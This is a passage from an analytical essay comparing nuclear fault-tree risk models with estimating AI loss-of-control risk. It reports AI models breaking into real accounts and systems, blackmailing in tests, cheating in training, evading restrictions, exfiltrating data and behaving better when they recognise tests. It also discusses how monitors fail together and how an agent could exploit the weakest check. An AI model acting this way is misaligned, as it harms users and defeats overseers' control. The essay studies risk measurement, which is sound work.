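Precursor analysis works for reactors because plants report what failed, what worked and for how long. A record of an AI near miss would need similar details:

| Detail in the record | What it helps estimate |
|---|---|
| Number of sessions in which the same action was possible | Rate of unauthorised actions |
| Which checks were running and which of them detected the action | Miss rates, and how often checks fail together |
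| When the action began, when somebody noticed and when it stopped | Response time |
| What harm was possible and when it would have become permanent | Intervention window, probability of irreversible harm |
| How the case came to light | Number of cases nobody found |
| Model version, instructions and access | Whether the case is still relevant |

Actual times can differ greatly from what an analyst would assume. One of the four hacking incidents took place in January 2026, and Anthropic identified it in August, a delay about 10,000 times the 30-minute response time in the worked tree.

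Unlike nuclear analysts, AI developers can also restart an incident from a chosen point and run it again. In one of the four incidents, an internal research model broke into other people's accounts but stopped as soon as it identified them as real. When Anthropic reran the incident, the model usually continued its attack, so the good outcome may have been luck.

Reruns partly answer Lewis and colleagues' objection to near misses, because they show which of the model's actions could easily have gone differently. Nobody can rerun Petrov's 1983 decision. However, reruns estimate only what the model would do, and the tree also needs probabilities for what the staff would do.

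### Rates measured in tests

Tests can supply rates for actions that are too rare or too dangerous for a company to wait for. Hugo Bowne-Anderson's summary *Reckless Agentic Behavior* gives figures from the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model. In Anthropic's monitoring, the model got round a restriction in fewer than 0.01 percent of its responses and transferred data without authorisation in fewer than 0.0002 percent. In tests of destructive behaviour in coding work, where evaluators wrote the opening of the exchange in advance, the rate was 18 to 25 percent for Mythos Preview and 40 to 48 percent for the older Claude Opus 4.6.

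The monitoring rates apply to all responses. If a company's agents produced 100 million responses a year, these rates would imply up to 10,000 evaded restrictions and 200 unauthorised transfers, plus any that the monitor missed. The destructive-behaviour rate is conditional on a situation that invites such behaviour. To use it in the tree, an analyst would have to multiply it by how often such situations arise in real work.

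Tests can also measure how well the safeguards work. Anthropic found that the hacking filters on its Claude Fable 5 model would have blocked all three incidents it had studied in depth. But three successes are weak evidence, because the zero-failure formula still gives a mean miss rate of 20 percent, with a 95 percent upper limit of 63 percent.

MINT's *Agents and AI Security* (2026), a research group's newsletter, reports a larger test, using an experimental model called Hacker-Opus that cheated in training. Anthropic's routine monitors flagged 97 percent of the training environments in which it cheated at least 1 percent of the time. The monitors could still miss more than 3 percent of harmful actions, because each environment can give them many chances to detect cheating. If one detection is enough to flag an environment, a monitor that detects one cheating run in ten will flag 97 percent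 of environments that contain 33 cheating runs. Hacker-Opus's cheating was also explicit in its written reasoning, which might not be true of a more careful model.

A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. If it recognises a fraction *a* of tests and behaves perfectly in those, its measured rate of misbehaviour is (1 − *a*) times the rate in real use. The measured rate is then a tenth of the real one if the model recognises 90 percent of tests, and zero if it recognises them all.

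Tests can also overstate the probability of harmful action. After the hacking incidents, Anthropic built a simulated version of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the worst incident, was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models behaved this way about 30 percent of the time. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so they might behave better on real systems. But Mythos 5 had also said that it was in a simulation when it attacked real systems.

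Good results on an old test may not carry over to new situations. Anthropic reported substantial progress on its original blackmail tests, in which models facing a threat to their goals had blackmailed people. In later case studies, Anthropic looked for other failures, such as altering records, hiding a code change or mislabelling a transcript. The aim was to find concrete examples that developers could then measure, so the case studies are more useful for adding events to a fault tree than for estimating the probabilities of those events.

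### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

A test of 1,000 prompts may miss a behavior that occurs once in a million prompts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to estimate such rates without running a million prompts. For each prompt, they measure the probability p that the model produces the unwanted output. They can measure p even when it is tiny, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible output.

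They then look at how p for the worst prompt grows with the size of the sample. Using a result from the statistics of extreme values, they model the relationship as

−ln p ≈ C · n^(−k),

where n is the number of prompts and C and k are constants fitted to the worst prompts in the test. Suppose that the worst of 100 prompts has a probability of one in a billion, and the worst of 1,000 has one in a million. The exponent has gone from 9 to 6, a division by 1.5. Dividing by 1.5 again for each further tenfold increase gives one in 10,000 for the worst of 10,000 prompts, 0.2 percent for the worst of 100,000 and 1.7 percent for the worst of a million. A small test in which no harmful output ever appeared can therefore give warning of trouble at a larger scale.

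Jones and colleagues successfully forecast behaviour at up to 1,000 times the number of prompts they had tested. For misuse, 86 percent of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the measured risk, which is accurate enough to help estimate the rate of unauthorised actions in the worked tree. The method can find the worst case among many similar requests, but it assumes that the extra prompts are of the same kind as the tested ones, so it cannot forecast what a model will do in a kind of situation missing from the sample.

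### What a clean record can prove

If n sessions pass without harm, the 95 percent upper limit on the rate of harm is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Barrett and colleagues applied the same formula to years without a mistaken launch. For large n, the limit is very close to 3/n, because −ln 0.05 is about 3.

A company with 10,000 harmless sessions can therefore put the rate below 3 in 10,000. If it then runs a million sessions a year, its record is consistent with up to 300 harmful ones a year. To keep the chance of even one harmful session below 1 percent a year, the rate has to be below one in 100 million. Proving that would take 300 million harmless sessions, or 300 years of operation.

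Other industries have the same difficulty. Murray and colleagues cite an American aviation rule that failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Showing this from flight records alone would take 3 billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 aircraft flying non-stop for a year. Engineers therefore have to combine evidence about the parts.

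Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from August 2026, includes a clean record of this kind. Anthropic searched recent evaluations it had run inside its sandbox, a walled-off test environment, and found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach outside systems. The upper limit on the chance of a breakout per run would be 0.3 percent if the search covered 1,000 runs, and three in a million if it covered a million. Either limit would apply only to future runs that gave models similar reasons and opportunities to break out.

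Suppose a dangerous situation arises once in a million sessions, and the agent does harm in 80 percent of such cases. A million sessions would then have a 45 percent chance of passing without harm. If they did, the company could calculate an upper limit of three harmful sessions per million. That limit would be valid for the agent's current job, but not for a new job in which the situation arose once in 1,000 sessions, where the company should expect 800 harmful sessions per million.

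The company can estimate the agent's behaviour in that situation only from sessions in which the situation arose. After one harmless case, the upper limit on the probability of harm is 95 percent, and with no cases there is no limit. Anthropic had no such cases before the hacking incidents, because it had never tested a model on an exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the internet was real and had no intended solution within its scope. Among 481 million transcripts, one in 69 million was a harmful run of this kind, but in a test built around the situation, Mythos 5 was willing to do severe harm about 80 percent of the time.

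### Experts, forecasters and simulated experts

Some probabilities are hard to estimate from counts or tests, such as the probability that an uncontained action does irreversible harm, or that a company's AI is waiting for an opportunity to evade human control. Experts could estimate these, but most published estimates are for much broader outcomes.

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Respondents gave a median probability of 5 percent, and a mean of 16 percent, that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Other respondents estimated the probability that this would happen because people could not control advanced AI. Their median was 10 percent and their mean was 19 percent. The second outcome is part of the first, so it cannot be more likely. Chance differences between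 the two groups may explain part of the gap, but *Support Theory* predicts this pattern, because naming a cause makes an event seem more probable.

*Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a forecasting tournament in which AI experts gave a median probability of 3 percent for human extinction caused by AI by 2100, and superforecasters gave 0.38 percent. Individual researchers differ even more. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, has put the risk at 10 to 20 percent within three decades. Yann LeCun, another neural network pioneer, has put it below 0.01 percent, and Roman Yampolskiy, who worked with Baum and Barrett on expert disagreement, has put it above 99 percent.

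One way to choose between experts would be to favour those who have predicted AI progress well. The tournament's organisers checked four such forecasts in 2025, three about benchmarks and one about whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. On average, superforecasters had given the actual results a probability of 9.7 percent, and AI experts 24.6 percent. AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a probability of 2.3 percent and AI experts 8.6 percent.

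This is a reason to trust superforecasters less on how fast AI will advance. It does not show that their estimates of extinction risk are too low, because those also depend on whether people can keep control of AI. The organisers found no clear relationship between participants' short-term accuracy and their views on long-term risk.

Expert judgement is more promising for narrower steps that somebody has experience with. A security engineer who has handled hundreds of alerts may be able to estimate how often tired staff dismiss a genuine one, and the company could check the estimate by planting realistic test alerts. Nobody has comparable experience of irreversible harm from AI. Jackson and colleagues note that experts struggle to give informed answers without data, and that analysts often turn to experts because existing tests do not measure the inputs to their models.

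AI models simulating experts are cheaper than human experts and always available, but the 2025 cyber study found large gaps between their estimates and human ones. Jackson and colleagues cite research in which simulated experts favoured contexts that were common in their training data and different models gave inconsistent answers. They also warn of circularity, since the estimates would come from the same kind of system whose risk is being estimated. An AI that was waiting for a chance to escape human control would have a reason to give a low estimate.

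### How developers state the risk

Anthropic has published overall judgements of the risk from its own models, expressed in words. In a pilot report, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of misaligned autonomous actions contributing substantially to a later catastrophe. METR reviewed the report independently.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report has a more explicit structure, which Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* sets out claim by claim. The report splits the risk into known misalignment, unknown misalignment that affects a model's behaviour broadly, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. The risk from each is the probability that it occurs, multiplied by the expected harm if it does and by the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. This is close to the arithmetic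 of a fault tree, but the inputs are phrases such as "very unlikely" and "likely to be mitigated". The resulting total is "very low", which Anthropic raised to "low" to allow for uncertainty.

Verbal estimates avoid false precision, but readers may interpret them very differently. In the 1950s, the American intelligence analyst Sherman Kent asked colleagues what odds they had meant by a "serious possibility" of an attack on Yugoslavia, a phrase they had all approved. Their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent. As with probability bands, the range grows proportionally wider when an analyst multiplies the probabilities that several such phrases stand for.

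The report is least confident about misalignment that appears only in particular contexts, which a long run of ordinary sessions is also least likely to reveal. It argues in part that a model would need a good deal of planning to cause a catastrophe, and that monitoring would catch this planning at least once. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic failed to notice its models' intrusions into real systems until events at OpenAI prompted it to review old transcripts.

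If monitoring has caught no signs of such planning, the 95 percent upper limit on the expected number of signs is three when monitoring would catch every sign and 30 when it would catch only one in ten. The claim that the risk is low therefore depends partly on the monitors' miss rate, which Anthropic could estimate by planting test cases among its transcripts.

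## Which weaknesses of the nuclear models carry over to AI

Better data would not fix every weakness of the nuclear models. Like those models, a fault tree for AI will omit causes that nobody thought of, and some of its most important probabilities will come from a prior. Six other weaknesses need closer comparison because AI makes some of them worse and others easier to study.

### One cause behind several safeguards

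A crisis weakened several American checks on false alarms at once, because strategic intelligence or a broken sensor could substitute for a second sensor's warning. Barrett and colleagues found a similar pattern in descriptions of the Russian system. When forces are on high alert, the satellite signal may matter less for activating the leaders' communications. Radar data alone can also be enough to trigger a "missile attack" signal, though the criteria for identifying a target may then be stricter.

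A fault tree can represent a shared cause if the analyst knows about it, and the 2013 model does this by giving crises their own branch. Causes that nobody has identified and safeguards that create new hazards are harder to include. Scott Sagan has argued that redundancy can cause accidents, because extra safeguards make a system more complicated and people rely on one another to catch mistakes. One of his examples is a B-52 bomber that crashed near Thule, Greenland, in January 1968 with four nuclear bombs on board. Its crew had been watching the early-warning radar there to report whether an enemy had destroyed it. If the crash had set off a bomb and destroyed the radar, it would have looked like the kind of attack the crew was there to confirm.

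The National Academies describe a related effect in a model by the economist Thomas Schelling. In the model, a state that fears a surprise attack puts extra, less reliable warning systems on alert. This makes it less likely to miss a real attack but more likely to receive a false alarm, just when a false alarm is most dangerous.

In an AI company, the extra safeguard may be another AI model, which adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the model it checks. Several research teams have measured how often models share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard of 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent for random guesses. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures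 were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

These figures cover only the questions that both models got wrong, whereas a fault tree needs to know how often both fail. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured this with 15 models that judged whether claims were true. If two checks have miss rates m₁ and m₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the probability that both miss is

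m₁m₂ + ρ · √[m₁(1 − m₁) · m₂(1 − m₂)].

In the worked tree for AI loss of control, the monitor missed 10 percent of harmful actions and the review missed 20 percent. If their errors are independent, 2 percent of harmful actions get past both. The average correlation between the models' written answers was about 0.25. If the errors of the monitor and the review were correlated that strongly, 5 percent would get past both, or one action a year instead of 0.4.

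Choosing a checker from another family of models may do little to avoid this. Gorbett and colleagues tested simple classifiers that read a model's judgement from its internal activity. The average correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but the share of false claims that both models accepted hardly changed, at 9.8 percent within families and 8.9 percent across them. With another type of classifier, that share was slightly higher across families. The benefit of a lower correlation can also be lost if the new checker misses more harmful actions. In the worked tree, a correlation of 0.36 means that both checks miss 6.3 percent of harmful actions. If the company switched to a reviewer with a correlation of 0.26 that missed 30 percent instead of 20, both would miss 6.6 percent. The share of false claims that both models accepted ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent between individual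 pairs, so a company should test the pair it plans to use.

Adding more models helps less than it seems. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were logically related, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, although fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. If k judges have an average correlation of φ, they are worth

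k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

independent votes. With φ at 0.39, nine judges are worth 2.2 votes, and no number of judges with that correlation could be worth more than 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 91 percent of the time, not the 99.99 percent that independent judges would achieve.

Even an analyst who measures the correlation between every pair of checks can underestimate how often they all fail. Suppose that three checks each miss half of all harmful actions and that any two of them are independent. All three would miss 12.5 percent of actions if they were fully independent, but the true figure could be anywhere from 0 to 25 percent. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen 2026), 67 models from 21 providers all failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 percent, about 2.5 times the rate predicted from the correlations between pairs. With only 17 such problems,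 that ratio is uncertain.

Some shared errors come from the test itself. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that 37 models all failed the same 160 questions out of more than 12,000, and attributes some of their agreement on wrong answers to flaws in the test. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree. Judging exam questions also differs from watching an AI agent at work, where errors could be more or less correlated.

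Shared causes of failure are probably a worse problem for AI checks than for infrared satellites and radars, which detect different physical signals. But they are much easier to measure for AI checks, because a company can run two checks on thousands of planted cases and count how often both fail. Nobody can stage thousands of nuclear crises to see which safeguards fail together.

### Near misses that support opposite conclusions

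Sagan and the political scientist Benoît Pelopidas emphasise the role of luck in nuclear near misses, and Pelopidas warns that mistaking luck for control makes people overconfident. Bruno Tertrais sees much the same record as evidence that the safeguards worked. Analysts who build a fault tree have to take a side, sometimes without noticing, because the effect of a near miss on their estimate depends on how they divide the system into safeguards.

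Suppose a tree has two barriers. The first has stopped all eight alarms so far, so the zero-failure estimate of its failure probability is 1/10. The second has never been needed, so its estimate is 1/2. The estimated chance of an alarm getting past both is therefore 5 percent. Then, in a ninth alarm like Petrov's in 1983, the equipment reports an attack and the duty officer dismisses it.

If the first barrier is the whole warning centre, including the officer, it has now stopped nine alarms out of nine, and the estimate falls to 1/11 × 1/2, or 4.5 percent. If the first barrier is the equipment alone, it has failed once in nine trials, and the officer counts as the second barrier's first success. The estimate rises to 2/11 × 1/3, or 6.1 percent. With hundreds of serious alarms, the two estimates would probably converge, but the nuclear record has only a handful.

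A near miss in one country may also be a poor guide to another. In January 2018, people in Hawaii received a false warning of a North Korean missile attack. The National Academies give three reasons why the American government did not overreact: other sensors showed no attack, the officers responsible immediately reported their mistake, and officials did not think North Korea was likely to attack Hawaii. They then draw on an article by Sagan to imagine the same false warning in North Korea. Its warning system depends on radar and has less redundancy, its officers might be afraid to admit an error, and recent statements by President Trump could have made an American attack seem likely.

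AI developers can settle some disputes about how much an outcome depended on luck by running the model through the same situation again. Reruns with Anthropic's research model, for example, showed that its restraint had been a weak barrier. But a result from one company may not apply to another with different models and checks, just as we can learn little about North Korea from the Hawaii incident.

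### Whether survival counts as evidence

Barrett and colleagues checked their model against 37 years without a mistaken launch. Some researchers would object that people can only ever observe a history that they survived. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) makes the argument with a toy model, in which a catastrophe has probability P and observers survive it with probability Q. Among observers who are still alive, the proportion with a catastrophe in their past is

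PQ / (1 − P + PQ),

which is less than P unless survival is certain. If P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1, the proportion is 1/11, so survivors who took it as the probability of catastrophe would be 5.5 times too low.

In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom coined the term "anthropic shadow" for the histories that nobody could observe. They argued that the historical record is no guide to the probability of events that would certainly cause extinction.

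Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that this leaves out half of the evidence. Survival is more likely if catastrophes are rare, so the fact of having survived is itself evidence that they are. Suppose that k catastrophes occurred over n periods and that observers survived them all. The probability of this history is proportional to

Pᵏ · (1 − P)ⁿ⁻ᵏ · Qᵏ.

The last factor does not contain P, so it does not affect comparisons between values of P. The history best supports P = k/n, the observed frequency, just as a series of coin tosses would.

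Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies the same history but whose life was never in danger. The Martian could have seen the Earth destroyed, so the anthropic shadow does not apply, and the observed frequency is a good estimate. A person on Earth has essentially the same evidence and should reach the same conclusion.

Thomas expects some philosophers to dispute the premise about how people should reason about which observer they are. An anthropic shadow can still arise if people should reason as if they were drawn at random from everyone alive at their own date across many possible worlds, but this is an unusual rule.

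If Thomas is right, the years without a nuclear war count as evidence. They are nearly 15 times as probable if the yearly risk is 0.02 percent as if it is 7 percent, the two ends of the 2013 model's 90 percent interval. Even if Thomas is wrong, the anthropic shadow would be only partial, because many nuclear wars would leave survivors to record them.

The more serious problem is that the record is short, and the record for AI is even shorter. The formula that gave an upper limit of 8 percent a year after 37 years without a war would give an upper limit of 63 percent a year after three years without an AI catastrophe. Even that figure assumes that the AI systems of those years could have caused a catastrophe, because a year in which they could not provides no evidence about whether people can control them.

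### Evidence that goes out of date

The alarm counts in the 2013 model were about 30 years old when the model was published and are now more than 40. Barrett and colleagues defended using them by arguing that the warning systems still combined satellites with radars. That argument supports the tree's structure better than it supports the numbers. If the yearly counts are in chronological order, an analyst who used the 1977 rate would have been wrong by a factor of almost six by 1983.

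Companies replace AI models within months, so an estimate can become outdated much faster. Jackson and colleagues point out that attackers and defenders also change their methods from month to month, while most AI risk models represent a single moment. Analysts could model these changes, but would then have more numbers to estimate. They could instead revise a simpler model often, though workshop participants feared the field had too few resources to keep up.

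It will also become harder to compare attacks made with and without AI, because once most attackers use AI, there will be few new records of attacks without it. Jackson and colleagues expect that researchers may then be able to measure AI's effect only through experiments with recruited participants.

AI developers collect new data far more quickly than nuclear commands do. A million harmless sessions put the rate of harm below about 3 in a million for the model that ran them. When a new model arrives, an analyst might give each old session a tenth of the weight of a new one, which raises the limit to 30 in a million until the new model has its own record. The choice of weight is a judgement, and for a very different model the right weight might be close to zero.

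Evidence about the rest of the tree may last longer, because a new model does not necessarily change how quickly staff respond to an alarm or which systems the agent can reach. But the measured correlations between models' errors could soon be out of date. Kohli's panel included GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models have more errors in common, so the correlations between newer models could be higher.

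### Agents that choose

An engineer can give a relief valve a fixed failure probability because its failures are not timed to coincide with a stuck burner. A terrorist or an AI agent with a goal may look for the time and route most likely to succeed, so the probability that a safeguard fails depends partly on what the opponent knows about it.

The 2013 model assumes that terrorists strike at random times. If they always struck during a crisis, the Safe Calm estimate for false alarms that they cause and that reach the leaders would rise about 600-fold, from 0.0000008 to 0.0005 a year. That is still below the 0.003 a year from ordinary alarms but no longer negligible.

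Governments also react to each other. The National Academies describe Schelling's "dynamics of mutual alarm", in which two states end up in a war that neither wants. One state raises its alert level to deter an attack. The other takes this as preparation for an attack and raises its own alert level, which gives both more reason to strike first. A fault tree has no natural way to represent this feedback loop.

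Fixed probabilities can even lead an analyst to strengthen the wrong safeguard. Suppose that an AI agent can do harm by two routes. In the company's records, 90 percent of attempts used the first route, where the checks miss 4 percent, and 10 percent used the second, where they miss 20 percent. This table shows the share of attempts that would succeed:

| Improvement | Agent uses routes as in the records | Agent always uses the weaker route |
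|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6% | 20% |
| Halve the miss rate on the first route | 3.8% | 20% |
| Halve the miss rate on the second route | 4.6% | 10% |

The records favour improving the first route. Against an agent that knows where the checks are weak, this achieves nothing.

Other methods can represent choice. The National Academies list adversarial risk analysis and game theory, which models the moves of opponents whose preferences and abilities the analyst can describe. They also list agent-based models, which simulate individuals who follow set rules. All three need information about the opponent's aims and knowledge, which may be hard to get.

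An AI company can instruct its own model to try to get past the checks and count how often the model succeeds, which no government can do with real terrorists. But a model with hidden goals might hold back in such a test, and it might also have learned which mistakes the checks share.

Many unauthorised actions may involve no strategy, and average rates suit those well enough. A company could therefore keep those actions in one branch of its tree and add another branch for a strategic agent. The second branch would use the miss rate on the weakest route instead of the average.

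### Measures that move the risk elsewhere

A measure that makes mistaken launches less likely may make deliberate attacks more likely. Barrett and colleagues saw this danger in both measures they modelled, moving submarines farther away and lowering alert levels. They suggested developing ways to verify the submarine positions that each country reports, and having test teams keep checking whether the other side could detect the lower alert levels.

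The tree leaves out deliberate attack, so it cannot show whether lowering alert levels is worthwhile. If both countries spent half their time on lowered alert, the mean risk of a mistaken launch in the base case would fall from 0.02 to about 0.01 a year. If the two kinds of war are equally bad, the measure is worth taking only if it adds less than 0.01 a year to the risk of a deliberate attack. But if leaders would launch on only one in a hundred of the alarms that reach them, the benefit, and therefore the acceptable increase, falls to about 0.00025 a year, 40 times less.

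Deterrence theory gives a reason to expect some of these transfers. Schelling described a "threat that leaves something to chance", in which a government makes a threat believable by accepting a risk that events will get out of control. Stationing American nuclear weapons in allied countries was partly an application of this idea. Removing the risk could weaken the threat and perhaps make an attack on an ally more likely.

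Reducing risk now can also increase it later. The National Academies point out that Kennedy's blockade of Cuba increased the immediate danger of war, but leaving the missiles in place might have created a greater danger later.

Some safety measures don't have this problem. A more accurate sensor, for example, reduces false alarms without making a surprise attack easier. The analyst has to consider each measure separately and include the risks it might increase.

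The 2017 study of the dispute between Bostrom and Goertzel contains a similar trade-off for AI, between confining a system and letting it learn human values. There are no data on either effect, but the study's fault tree includes both, so an analyst can at least compare them under different assumptions. A tree that ended with the AI's escape would show only the benefit of confinement.
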